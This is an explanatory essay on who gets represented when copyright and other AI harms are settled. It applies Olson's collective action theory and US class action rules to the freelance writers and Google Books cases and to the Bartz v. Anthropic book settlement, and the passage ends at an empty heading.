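# Who is represented when AI harms are settled: large rights holders, individual creators and everyone else

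## Who can afford to sue, and how class actions pool small claims

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video on request, and developers train them on very large collections of existing work. Developers copied much of that work without asking its owners. Authors, record labels, picture agencies and newspapers have sued, mostly in the United States. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported dozens of copyright suits over AI training and development in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (January 2026). Other people have sued over harms unrelated to copyright, such as the use of their faces in a face-recognition database or the death of a relative who had used a chatbot.

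Some of these suits end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays money or promises to change something and the plaintiff gives up the claim. Whether a settlement does anything for people who took no part in it depends on who was able to sue and whether a court let those plaintiffs act for others. Large rights holders are usually well placed to sue. A rights holder is whoever owns a copyright or an exclusive licence to it, which may be a company and not the person who made the work. Diffuse affected parties are badly placed to sue because they are large groups whose members each bear a harm too small, too hard to prove or too little recognised in law to be worth a lawsuit of their own.

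### Why large groups stay unorganised

The imbalance is much older than AI. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Many social scientists at the time took for granted that they would.

Farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports, for example, each have a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. A farmer who pays dues to a lobby for the tariff bears their full cost but gets only one farmer's share of the benefit, and a farmer who pays nothing gets the same share. One farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes.

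The larger a group is, the smaller each member's share of what it wins. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry, illustrates this with numbers. If an industry has two equal firms, each keeps half of whatever its own lobbying wins and notices when the other slacks, so the two will bargain. With ten members, each keeps a tenth. With a million, each keeps a millionth, and nobody can tell whether any one member took part. Let V be what the whole group would gain, C the cost of winning it, and N the number of equal members. The group would be better off acting whenever V is greater than C, but a single member has a reason to act alone only when V/N is greater than C. A large group can remain indefinitely in a situation where the first condition holds and the second does not.

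Olson saw one way for larger groups to organise, which was to attach a private reward or penalty to joining (a "selective incentive"). Unions made membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations deducted dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives. But people who are already well placed find such incentives more easily. Doctors and lawyers generally organised before trade unions did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson listed migrant farm workers, consumers and taxpayers among the groups that remain unorganised and "suffer in silence".

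Many large groups do act, however. People form unions and campaign groups, and millions vote although one vote hardly ever changes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* offers several explanations. Some people misjudge their own interests. Others care about more than themselves, since hardly any member of the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment can have had a personal stake in the death penalty. Sometimes an entrepreneur organises the group for a private reason, as a senator may champion the poor to win their votes.

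This reply refutes the strictest version of Olson's claim, that large groups never act unaided. It is weaker against his claim that some groups organize more readily than others. People volunteer their time to end executions, but few will do so to help several thousand strangers each recover a modest sum for a song. Claims like these are brought mainly because an entrepreneur organizes them, and in American courts that entrepreneur is a lawyer.

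### The arithmetic of one lawsuit

As an invented example, suppose that suing an AI developer for copying music costs $5 million, because the developer hires the same lawyers and experts whoever the plaintiff is. Suppose also that a plaintiff has an even chance of winning and that a winner collects $2,000 a song. American copyright law allows awards of this kind, called statutory damages, without proof of loss. They start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 a work if the infringement was wilful.

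| Who sues | Songs | Award on winning | Average award at even odds | Average result after paying $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record label | 10,000 | $20,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $5,000,000 gain |
| One songwriter | 3 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $4,997,000 loss |
| 10,000 songwriters together | 30,000 | $60,000,000 | $30,000,000 | $25,000,000 gain |

The label sues and the songwriter does not, though the developer did the same thing to both. Even if she were certain to win the maximum award on all three songs, the songwriter would collect $450,000, less than a tenth of the cost of suing. A court may also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, but at even odds she would still lose about $2.5 million on average, because she would bear the full cost whenever she lost. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would earn $2,000.

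If the average award fell below $1,000 a song, the label would also do better not to sue. But its threat to sue is credible under a wide range of assumptions, and the developer can make the same calculation, so a letter from the label starts a negotiation.

Olson's problem arises in the third row. Ten thousand songwriters could each put in $500 for an average return of $3,000. But before suing, they would have to find one another, collect the money and agree on who instructs the lawyer. A songwriter who kept her $500 would also still benefit if the suit pushed the developer into licensing music generally.

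A lawyer could advance the whole $5 million in return for a quarter of any award. The fee would be $15 million on a win, or $7.5 million on average at even odds. Because that average exceeds the $5 million outlay, the lawyer has a reason to take the case. Each songwriter would receive $4,500 on a win and risk nothing, without needing to know about the suit.

### How an American class action runs

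In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the result binds everyone who does not opt out. Judge Richard Posner wrote in *Thomas Riva v. Pella Corporation* (2014), usually cited as *Eubank v. Pella*, that class actions matter most when each claim is too small to justify a separate suit, because people would otherwise get no relief, however good their claims.

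Rule 23 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021) sets the procedure for class actions in federal courts. One or more members of the group, called the named plaintiffs, file the suit and must satisfy four conditions. The group must be too numerous for everyone to join as a plaintiff, its members must share questions of law or fact, and the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest. The named plaintiffs must also "fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class", a requirement known as adequate representation.

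A lawsuit can proceed as a class action only if a judge certifies the class. In a suit for money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. In the songwriters' case, the shared question might be whether training on music without a licence infringes copyright. An individual question would be whether a particular songwriter still owns her songs, and if there are too many questions like that, the judge will not certify the class. The judge's order also defines the class and appoints class counsel, the lawyers who act for everyone in it. Rothstein and Willging (2010) note in *Managing Class Action Litigation*, a guide for federal judges, that the definition identifies who can receive relief, whom the judgment binds and who must be notified of the case.

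Next, each class member whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort must receive an individual notice in plain language, by post or electronically. The notice must explain the claims, the binding effect of a judgment and how to opt out. A member who opts out gives up any payment from the case but keeps the right to sue. Anyone who does nothing stays in the class. This default avoids the farmers' problem because nobody has to volunteer. It fits an exception that Olson allowed from the start, for groups backed by coercion or some special device.

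Most certified class actions never reach a verdict. Posner cited a study of federal class actions from 2005 to 2007 in which all 30 certified cases had settled. The two sides often agree before a class is certified, then ask the judge to certify one only for the settlement. Class members may then learn of the suit, the proposed deal and the deadline for leaving the class from a single letter. The committee that amended Rule 23 in 2018 described this combined notice as common, in a note printed in *FRCP 23 2018 Amendments Redline* (2019).

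A class settlement takes effect only if a judge approves it. If approval looks likely, the judge orders notice to class members, who can then object without leaving the class. The judge then holds a hearing, usually called the fairness hearing, to decide whether the deal is "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

If the judge approves the settlement, class members can no longer bring the claims listed in its release, even if they never opened the notice. Where payment depends on sending in a form, a songwriter who overlooks the notice loses her claim and receives nothing for it. That is a small loss if she would never have sued, but a real one if she had a strong claim and a lawyer willing to take it.

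### Whose interests the class lawyers serve

The lawyer who makes the suit possible also has her own interests. Her fee comes out of the settlement, and the defendant cares about the total cost, not how the class and its lawyer divide it. A settlement with a modest total and a generous fee can therefore benefit both sides' lawyers at the expense of the class. The named plaintiffs are supposed to supervise class counsel, but class counsel usually picks them, and Posner thought they rarely had real control.

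Olson's argument applies here too. If a songwriter could raise everyone's payment by five per cent by spending a month on the court file, she would gain $225 herself.

In the Pella case, over windows that allegedly let in water and rotted their frames, the lead named plaintiff was the lead lawyer's father-in-law. When the other four named plaintiffs opposed the settlement, the lawyer replaced them with four who supported it. The deal gave class counsel $11 million and gave window owners only a right to file claims, under low caps and subject to a long list of defences. Class counsel valued the deal at $90 million, which would have made their fee a reasonable 12 per cent, while Pella's own estimate was $22.5 million. Judge Posner concluded that the class could expect no more than $8.5 million, in a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Posner tosses 'scandalous' settlement, says judge didn't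 heed danger signs*. The lawyers therefore stood to get more than all their clients combined. The trial judge had approved the settlement in two orders of two pages each. It reached the appeals court, which overturned it, only because some class members had objected and then appealed.

Pella is an extreme case, but it is hard to say what a typical class action looks like. In 2010, Rothstein and Willging complained that judges often could not find out how many class members had claimed or what they had received.

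The judge is badly placed to catch this sort of thing. American judges rely on two opposing sides to dig up the facts, and once the sides have settled, both want approval. So Rule 23 sets out what the judge must consider:

- whether the named plaintiffs and class counsel have represented the class adequately
- whether the two sides bargained at arm's length
- whether the relief is adequate, given the risk and delay of a trial, the way money will reach people, the lawyers' fees and any side agreements
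- whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to one another

Rothstein and Willging describe warning signs in class action settlements. One is a clause that returns unclaimed money to the defendant, particularly when few people will complete the claim form. Another is a defendant's promise not to contest the lawyers' fee. They also warn of the "reverse auction", in which a defendant facing several rival class actions settles with the weakest lawyer. Their main remedy is to tie the fee to the money that people actually receive.

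The last item in the rule's list matters most when class members want different things. A class may include songwriters with registered songs and songwriters without, and more money for one group means less for the other. The judge can split such a class into subclasses with separate lawyers, which Rothstein and Willging note generally means the parties must negotiate again. Courts have thrown out or refused to approve settlements over problems of this kind, including Google's deal with authors and publishers over scanned books.

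### Settlements that no judge reads

The rules for class settlements don't apply when a record label settles its own suit. The label and the developer sign a contract, the label drops the case, and usually no judge reviews the terms. The parties can keep the price secret, and often do. The same is true for the named plaintiffs in a proposed class action if they settle only their own claims before certification, because Rule 23 requires court approval only when a settlement covers the claims of a certified class or one that the parties ask the court to certify.

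Courts supervise class settlements because people can lose rights under them without having agreed to anything. A private settlement doesn't bind outsiders, so a songwriter can still sue an AI developer after a record label settles with it. But she gets no money from that settlement, may never learn what the label's songs were worth, and loses the chance that a plaintiff with $5 million to spend would win a ruling she could use. A class settlement may pay her, and its terms are public, but it can also end her claim without her knowing.

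### What a claimant needs under copyright law

The songwriter in the example had three valid claims. Many real creators whose work an AI developer copied have fewer, or none, because copyright law's rules for who has a valid claim are unrelated to how much anyone lost.

The right to sue belongs to the copyright owner, who may not be the author. An author normally owns the copyright in a new work at first but can sell it, and an employer generally owns what employees create on the job. An author who sold a copyright in return for royalties can usually still sue as a "beneficial owner." In music, the composition and the recording carry separate copyrights, and a songwriter may have signed the composition to a publisher while a label owns the recording. How much of a settlement reaches the songwriter then depends on old contracts.

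The owner of an American work has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. Registration is cheap and can be done late, but under section 412 of the Copyright Act, reproduced in Justia's *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement* (2021), an owner who waits too long can collect neither statutory damages nor legal fees, with a few exceptions. For a published work, registration has to come before the copying starts or within three months of first publication, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*. Unpublished works have no grace period.

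Suppose the songwriter released her songs in 2019, a developer copied them in 2023, and she registered them in 2025 when she found out. She can sue only for her provable loss and whatever profit she can trace to the copying. If the loss is a licence fee of $40 a song, her claim is worth $120. If the label had registered equally late, its claim would be worth $400,000, and it would not sue either. Its advantage in the table comes from statutory damages as much as from size. A company that releases music every week can register its songs routinely, but a part-time songwriter has to know that the rule exists. Lawyers who build a class action around statutory damages have a clear reason to leave out late registrants.

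Even a registered owner has to get past fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, where it helps the copier if the copy serves a new purpose (is "transformative") and does not just stand in for the original.
2. The nature of the work, where copying a poem or a song is harder to excuse than copying a list of facts.
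3. The amount copied, and how important that part is to the whole work.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The fourth fair use factor determines which losses count. Sales lost to a copy of a book are a familiar harm, because the law treats the book as property and the copy as a taking of it. Other losses count for little, such as the commissions an illustrator loses when her clients switch to an image generator. The drawings she would have made don't exist, so nobody has copied them. The generator may also closely imitate her style without reproducing any one picture, and copyright protects particular works, not styles.

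Judges disagree about whether competition from AI-generated works counts under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns harm to the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in a suit by book authors against the AI developer Anthropic, rejected the argument that training would lead to a surge of competing works. According to Cleary Gottlieb's summary of the ruling, the Copyright Act does not count competition from non-infringing output as a harm. Days later Judge Vincent Chhabria, in a suit by other authors against Meta, thought that a flood of machine-written books might count, under a theory known as market dilution. He ruled for Meta on this point because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of dilution. The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in May, in guidance that does not bind courts.

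Pooling claims in a class action cannot help people whose loss the law does not recognise. If courts accept market dilution as a harm, some of these people could sue, but only if they own copied works and can prove the effect. Proving it would probably require sales data and expert economists. A publisher with ten thousand titles could pay for such a study out of one year's budget, but an illustrator or a novelist could not.

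## Earlier settlements that courts rejected: freelance writers and Google Books

In 2011 American courts rejected two large copyright settlements, one for freelance journalists and one for the owners of books that Google had scanned. Experienced lawyers had negotiated both deals, and both offered substantial payments. The judges objected that the negotiators did not share the interests of everyone the deals would bind.

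### The asbestos case behind the rule

The law on conflicts within a class comes mainly from the Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997). Twenty companies wanted to settle all the asbestos claims against them at once, including claims nobody had yet filed. The class included hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions. Some were already ill, while others had breathed asbestos but showed no sign of disease and might fall ill years later or never.

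People who were ill wanted large immediate payments, while people who were still healthy needed a fund that would hold its value until they claimed. The deal did not adjust payments for inflation, and it capped how many people could leave it each year. Both terms hurt the healthy group, yet the same named plaintiffs had represented everyone. The Court found no "structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" and upheld the decision to throw the deal out. Each group needed representatives who understood that they acted for that group alone, even if the deal was good for the class as a whole.

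Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, the Court applied the same reasoning to claims of unequal value. Some workers' claims were worth more because the manufacturer had been insured when those workers were exposed. Paying everyone the same was also a choice about how to divide the money, and a lawyer for the workers with more valuable claims would have opposed it.

### Freelance writers and Category C

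The freelancers had sold articles to newspapers and magazines, which then put the articles into online databases such as LexisNexis without asking or paying the writers again. In June 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Tasini* that this infringed the writers' copyright. The publishers had lost their main defence by the time mediation began in several class actions in January 2002, but they still argued that writers who knew about the databases had implicitly agreed to this use.

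In March 2005, twenty-one writers and three writers' associations reached a settlement that sorted articles by when the writer had registered the copyright. The prices below come from the appeal ruling, *In re Literary Works in Elec. Databases Litig* (2011).

| Category | Registration | Payment for an article first sold for $200 | Payment for an article first sold for $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early enough for statutory damages | $1,500 | $1,500 |
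| B | Before 31 December 2002, but too late for statutory damages | $150 | $375 |
| C | Later or never | $20 | $60 |

The Category A price fell to $1,200 after a writer's first fifteen articles for one publisher, and to $875 after thirty.

More than 99 per cent of the claims were in Category C. Registering cost only $30, and one fee could cover a year's articles, but the Authors Guild's *Freelance Settlement Update* notes that newspaper and magazine freelancers do not typically register.

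The publishers would pay at most $18 million, including legal fees and administrative costs. If claims and costs exceeded that limit, a clause known as the "C reduction" would cut payments for Category C, to zero if necessary, before any payments for Categories A or B were reduced.

Ten class members objected, led by Irvin Muchnick, a former official of the National Writers Union, but the trial judge approved the deal. In 2007 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw it out, ruling that courts had no power over claims for unregistered works, an issue the court had raised itself. The publishers and the settling writers both asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, which it did in *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick* in 2010. The justices gave no opinion on whether the settlement was fair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Copyright Registration Requirement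 and Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2010). That question went back to the Second Circuit, which rejected the deal in August 2011 by two votes to one.

### Why the unregistered writers needed their own lawyer

Judge John Walker, writing for the majority, thought that Category C claims needed a lower price because they were unregistered and therefore weaker. But he could not tell whether the discount was the right size, since no lawyer had been responsible for arguing for a smaller one.

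Some of the named plaintiffs owned unregistered articles as well as registered ones. Judge Chester Straub, who dissented, thought this gave them a reason to fight for every category. Judge Walker disagreed, reasoning that a writer with articles in all three categories cares only about her total. Such a writer could accept less for her unregistered articles in return for more on the others, which a writer with only unregistered articles could not do.

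Moving money from Category C to A and B was tempting because even writers with many unregistered articles could gain from it. Charles Chalmers, the objectors' lawyer, wrote in *Last Signature* (2013) that a first review had found 8,040 eligible articles in A and B and 306,000 in C. Moving $1 million from C to A and B would therefore take about $3 from each Category C article and add about $124 to each registered one. Someone with one registered article and twenty unregistered ones would gain about $59, while writers who had registered nothing would lose money.

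Judge Walker saw the C reduction as direct evidence of poor representation. The price formula already allowed for the weakness of unregistered claims, and nobody could explain to him why Category C should also bear the whole risk of an overrun. The parties said they had thought an overrun unlikely. By 2011 their own estimate put claims and costs within $300,000 of the limit, but the majority did not rely on this because the negotiators could not have known it.

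The majority also found it insufficient that respected mediators had overseen the talks and that the associations had looked after the interests of writers in general. It suggested three subclasses, one for each category of claim, with separate lawyers. It rejected a division into seven, which would have given every combination of claims its own group.

Judge Straub thought the class members had all suffered the same injury and that their claims differed only in strength. He warned that negotiators would now create needless subclasses for fear that a court would later overturn their settlements. Defence lawyers worried too, including Trask (2011), who called the ruling a "small doctrinal booby trap".

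### What the revised deal paid

Chalmers became the lawyer for Category C and negotiated new terms. These kept payments for A and B the same, removed the C reduction and raised payments for C by at least 14 per cent, so the payment for the $200 article rose from $20 to $22.80. Category C writers also shared a further $343,500. But only writers who had claimed by the first deadline, in September 2005, could collect.

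The judge approved the revised deal in June 2014. Publishers then filed 41,000 objections to individual claims, and the defendants would not pay the undisputed claims in the meantime. According to Publishers Weekly's *After 17 Years of Litigation, Freelance Writers Finally Collect*, 2,494 writers received $9,456,000, an average of about $3,800. The publishers also paid $3,906,000 in lawyers' fees and costs and $889,000 for administration. The cheques went out in April 2018.

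Those sums come to about $14.3 million, well under the old $18 million limit, so the C reduction would probably never have applied. The separate lawyer won Category C a modest rise and protection from that reduction. The 2011 ruling accounted for about three years of the delay, and the rest came from the 2007 ruling and the publishers' objections.

### Google's plan for books nobody had claimed

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large research libraries. People could search the text and see short excerpts called snippets. Google scanned more than 12 million books, including millions still under copyright, without asking the copyright holders. Authors filed a class action in 2005, publishers filed a related suit, and Google argued that its use of the books was fair use.

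The parties filed a settlement in October 2008 and, after hundreds of objections, replaced it with a narrower one in November 2009. The first version covered almost any foreign book published after 1989, because such books have American copyright automatically. The second excluded foreign books unless they had been registered in the United States by their owners or published in Canada, Britain or Australia. Judge Denny Chin described the revised terms in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011).

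For books it had already scanned, Google would pay owners who came forward at least $60 a book, and up to $300 if few people claimed. It set aside $45 million for this and promised more if needed. The deal would also let Google keep scanning, sell subscriptions to the whole collection, sell online access to single books and place advertisements beside book pages. Owners would receive 63 per cent of the revenue through a new body, the Book Rights Registry, and could also license their books to others.

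Under the proposed settlement, Google could not display a book that was still in print without the owner's permission, but it could sell an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. Many owners never would, because they did not know about the deal or because nobody could find them. Books whose owners cannot be found are known as orphan works. An independent fiduciary would make some decisions about unclaimed books, such as pricing. The registry would hold the owners' share of the money, spend some of it looking for them, and after ten years might give the rest to charity.

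One objector described her late grandfather's memoir, which he had self-published in 1988. His three daughters owned the copyright. Google would probably fail to trace them and treat the book as an orphan work, although the family knew who owned it.

The court received about 500 submissions on the two versions of the Google Books settlement, most of them opposed, and some 6,800 class members opted out. The objectors included France, Germany and two of Google's competitors, Amazon and Microsoft. VG Wort, a German collecting society (a body that licenses many creators' rights together and distributes the money), also objected. The National Federation of the Blind supported the settlement because it would make millions of books accessible to people who cannot read print.

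### Why Judge Chin refused

Judge Chin accepted that the two sides had bargained honestly and that the money was reasonable. He refused approval in March 2011 mainly because of what the deal would have allowed Google to do in the future.

The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books. Google's lawyer conceded that the company would not have tried to defend selling them without permission. In most class actions, members who stay silent give up claims over past conduct, but here their silence would have given Google a licence to sell their books. Judge Chin thought that Congress, not private companies with a stake in the result, should decide who looks after orphan works. He also worried that Google would have an effective monopoly over them, since any rival that copied the same books would risk being sued.

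Judge Chin also found conflicts within the class. Authors and publishers had separate subclasses, but he was troubled by other conflicts. Many academic authors wanted their work to circulate as widely as possible, while the Authors Guild and the publishers' association wanted to maximise income. Foreign owners had concerns of their own. The negotiators had little reason to search for missing owners, because Google could keep selling any book that stayed unclaimed. He suggested an opt-in deal, which would cover only owners who chose to join.

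The freelance and Google rulings suggest testing any class settlement on whether groups with conflicting interests had separate representation and whether the deal reaches beyond past conduct. A deal that does reach further can still be approved. The freelance settlement let publishers keep selling the articles unless a writer objected, and all three appeal judges accepted this term because the writers had sued to stop those same sales. A writer who refused future use still collected 65 per cent of her payment. Since that deal also treated silence as consent, silence alone cannot explain why Google's deal failed. Google wanted permission for a business that the lawsuit had not been about.

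### What refusal cost the authors

The parties never agreed on an opt-in version. Google had much less to gain from one, since it would have lost the unclaimed books. In 2012 five large publishers settled their own suit with Google on undisclosed terms. The authors asked the court to certify a class, but in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2013) the Second Circuit sent the case back for a decision on fair use first. In November 2013 Judge Chin ruled that the scanning and snippets were fair use. The Second Circuit agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the authors' appeal the next year, so the authors in the class received nothing.

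The best argument against strict review is that a judge can refuse a class settlement but cannot write a better one, so the group that the judge meant to protect may end up with no deal at all. Tang (2022), in *The Class Action as Licensing and Reform Device*, argues that copyright settlements often solve problems peculiar to one industry and lead to lasting legislation. The Amchem asbestos deal gives critics of strict review another example. Its main feature was postponing the claims of people who were not yet ill, and *An Experiment in Law Reform* reports that most states with many asbestos cases later adopted the same idea.

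Copyright owners kept the right to stop Google from selling their scanned books whole. That right matters to a family that wants control over a memoir, but to someone who wrote a forgotten textbook it may well be worth less than the $60 and share of future sales that the settlement offered.

The freelancers did better after their refusal because the publishers still needed a settlement. The Supreme Court had already decided the central legal question in the writers' favour, so a new lawyer for Category C had leverage. Google, by contrast, had an untested defence and won with it. Refusing a flawed deal is therefore much riskier for the weaker group when the defendant might win in court.

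Lawyers can also avoid a conflict by leaving the weaker group out of the class. The freelance settlement excluded scientific and medical research articles, and the Second Circuit did not consider this unfair because their authors could still sue. Authors' lawyers similarly left unregistered books out of the 2025 settlement with Anthropic.

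## Authors against Anthropic: which books the settlement covered

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. They said Anthropic had taken their books from pirate libraries, which give books away online without the copyright owners' permission, and copied them again to train the models that run Claude. They asked to represent other copyright owners in the same position.

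A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than anyone had recovered in a copyright suit. The settlement covers 482,460 books at roughly $3,000 each, although Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files. The payment is for the downloading, and the judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful.

### How training dropped out of the case

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, describes how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In early 2021 one of the company's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books instead, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei,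 wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

In 2024 Anthropic changed course and spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company put all the pirated and scanned files into a central library that it meant to keep forever, and its engineers picked sets of books from the library for training.

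Anthropic argued that fair use excused all this copying because it all served one purpose, training. Judge Alsup instead identified three uses and applied the four fair use factors to each.

Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training was fair use, because the models had learned statistical relationships between fragments of text and used them to write something new. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user a copy of their work, and he wrote that the case would have been different if it had. The authors argued that Anthropic was undercutting a market in licences for AI training. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop but held that the Copyright Act gives authors no right to it.

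Scanning was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy, and the digital file replaced it.

Judge Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so he would not treat the library as just a step towards training. Each pirated copy also replaced one that Anthropic could have bought. He wrote that buying the same book later did not cancel the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

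The judge sent the claims over pirated copies to trial, where statutory damages could reach $150,000 a book. The authors could expect nothing for training or scanning unless an appeals court overturned him. Anthropic could therefore be liable for a pirated novel it had never used for training, but not for one it had bought second-hand, scanned and trained on.

### Which copies the class action covered

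The authors' lawyers asked to represent the owners of both the pirated and the scanned books. In July 2025, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California certified a class only for books pirated from LibGen and PiLiMi (*Order on Class Certification*, 2025). His fair use ruling had ended most of the case on scanned books.

Books3 was dropped because it had only file names, one of which was just "math", while LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues that listed titles, authors and book numbers. Identifying the books in Books3 would have delayed the owners whose books were easy to identify.

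Many copyright owners of books in Books3 were still in the class, because the same books were in the other collections. Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each of the three collections. But *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by Johnson, a lead plaintiff, turned up only in Books3, so it was outside the class.

According to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*, Anthropic's lawyers opposed the class action, arguing that statutory damages already make each owner's claim worth suing over individually. Judge Alsup thought there would probably be no suit without a class, since few owners could match Anthropic's resources.

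Anthropic also argued that the plaintiffs could not represent academics and other writers who benefit from using AI models. In the Google Books case, Judge Chin had counted a similar disagreement among authors as a conflict. Judge Alsup thought opting out solved the problem, because an owner who wanted to let Anthropic use her book for free could leave the class and grant a license. Opting out was an easier answer in a suit over past copying than it would have been for Google's deal.

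Certification greatly increased the amount Anthropic stood to lose. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the company's theoretical liability at more than $70 billion, or about $150,000 for every book that ended up in the class. Anthropic asked an appeals court to undo the certification but settled in August 2025, before the court ruled and with a trial set for December.

### The conditions a book had to meet

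A class member must own the exclusive right to make copies of a book, or must have sold that right in return for royalties. An author and a publisher are therefore often both members for the same book, and they share one payment. The book had to meet five conditions:

- Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- It has an ISBN, the number that publishers have used to identify books since 1970, or an ASIN, the product number that Amazon gives to items it sells, including self-published e-books. The lawyers used these numbers to find the copyright record for each file.
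- Its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication. Courts presume that the facts in such a registration are true, which spared the lawyers from proving them book by book.
- Its owner registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of first publication. This is the rule for statutory damages.
- It appears on the Works List, a searchable table that class counsel compiled. Judge Alsup added this condition when he gave the settlement preliminary approval, so that nobody could argue later about which claims it had ended.

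The table applies the registration rules to five invented books, all of which Anthropic downloaded from LibGen in June 2021.

| First published | Registered | In the class? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | April 2018 | Yes |
| May 2021 | July 2021 | Yes, because the owner registered within three months of publication |
| March 2018 | September 2021 | No, because the owner registered after the download |
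| March 2012 | January 2019 | No, because the owner took more than five years to register |
| March 2018 | Never | No |

The owner who registered in 2019 could still collect statutory damages by suing on her own, because she registered before the download. She is outside the class because her lawyers would have had to prove the facts in her registration individually.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

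Class counsel built the list from all of the roughly seven million files, which Anthropic handed over, according to *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The website also explains the drop in numbers, and The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* gives the figures in rounded form. About three million files were duplicates, including extra copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, of which Anthropic had five. Another 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and most of those had no American registration. That left about 1.5 million English-language works, many of them unregistered or registered too late.

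On these figures, duplicates account for about 46 per cent of the drop. The list covers about 12 per cent of the four million or so distinct books, and no more than a third of the English ones. Anthropic's lawyers had earlier assumed five million distinct books, which would put the share just under 10 per cent. Either way, the owners of roughly nine in ten of the books Anthropic pirated get nothing from the settlement.

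### Who fell outside

Copyright exists without registration, and many authors never register their books. Judge Alsup noted that some self-published authors might have an Amazon number but no registration. The class definition does not mention nationality, but an Italian publisher that sells few books in America has little reason to register them there. Eight Italian publishers asked the court to widen the class.

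Other authors had relied on their publishers to register their copyrights. In *Anthropic Settlement Update*, Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams and bad deals, quotes an author whose first publisher registered two books but failed to register three. The author gets nothing for those three, a loss of about $4,500, and the publisher takes half of the money for the other two.

Most contributors to anthologies were also left out of the settlement. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that a publisher usually registers an anthology as a collection, which covers only the selection and arrangement of the pieces. To qualify, a short story would need its own registration and book number, which short stories rarely have. Translators can claim if they earn royalties from a listed translation, but not if they worked for a flat fee.

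People who write articles, reviews or blog posts had no part in the case. Judge Alsup mentioned that Anthropic may have copied passages from the plaintiffs' books while collecting book reviews, academic papers and blog posts for its library. Neither side made an issue of it, and he did not pursue it.

### Why the court kept the registration rule

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled every objection. She wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that people outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement, and that those outside this class had lost nothing because claims over unlisted books survive. She also repeated Judge Alsup's explanation that the registration rule meant every book in the class qualified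 for statutory damages and had a registration that could be used as evidence.

The rule on standing let the judge disregard the people with the most reason to complain about registration. Authors Alliance, a group that promotes wide access to authors' work, observed in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that the most substantial objections had come from outside the class. One class member whose objection failed has since filed an appeal, partly over the unregistered books.

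Another class member complained to the judge that the list counts each registration number as one work, although some of her registrations cover several books. *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (Currier, 2026) quotes her complaint from a news report. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that only listed works are in the class and that owners of unlisted works keep their claims. But an owner with four novels under one number would get one payment, and Anthropic might argue that the other three count as listed too.

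The best argument for the registration rule is that it avoids the conflict that led a court to reject the first freelance settlement, a decision Judge Alsup cited. If everyone in a class can collect statutory damages, there is no weaker group whose interests the lawyers could trade away.

A second class for unregistered books, with its own lawyer, would also have avoided the conflict. But that lawyer would have had little to win without statutory damages. Judge Alsup suggested that the price Anthropic later paid for a book would be evidence of the owner's actual loss. The settlement's administrator expects to spend about $15 million on notices and claims, or $31 per listed book. At that rate, if Anthropic paid $20 for a book, compensating its owner would cost more to administer than the owner would receive. Owners of unregistered books would also be harder to trace, since the registration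 records were a main source of names.

Excluded owners have probably lost something. Judge Alsup certified the class because he expected that owners would not sue alone, even though they could seek up to $150,000 a book. Someone with a $20 claim is much less likely to sue. Freelancers eventually received small payments for their unregistered articles, but the owner of an unregistered book that Anthropic pirated will usually receive nothing.

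### Notice and late opt-outs

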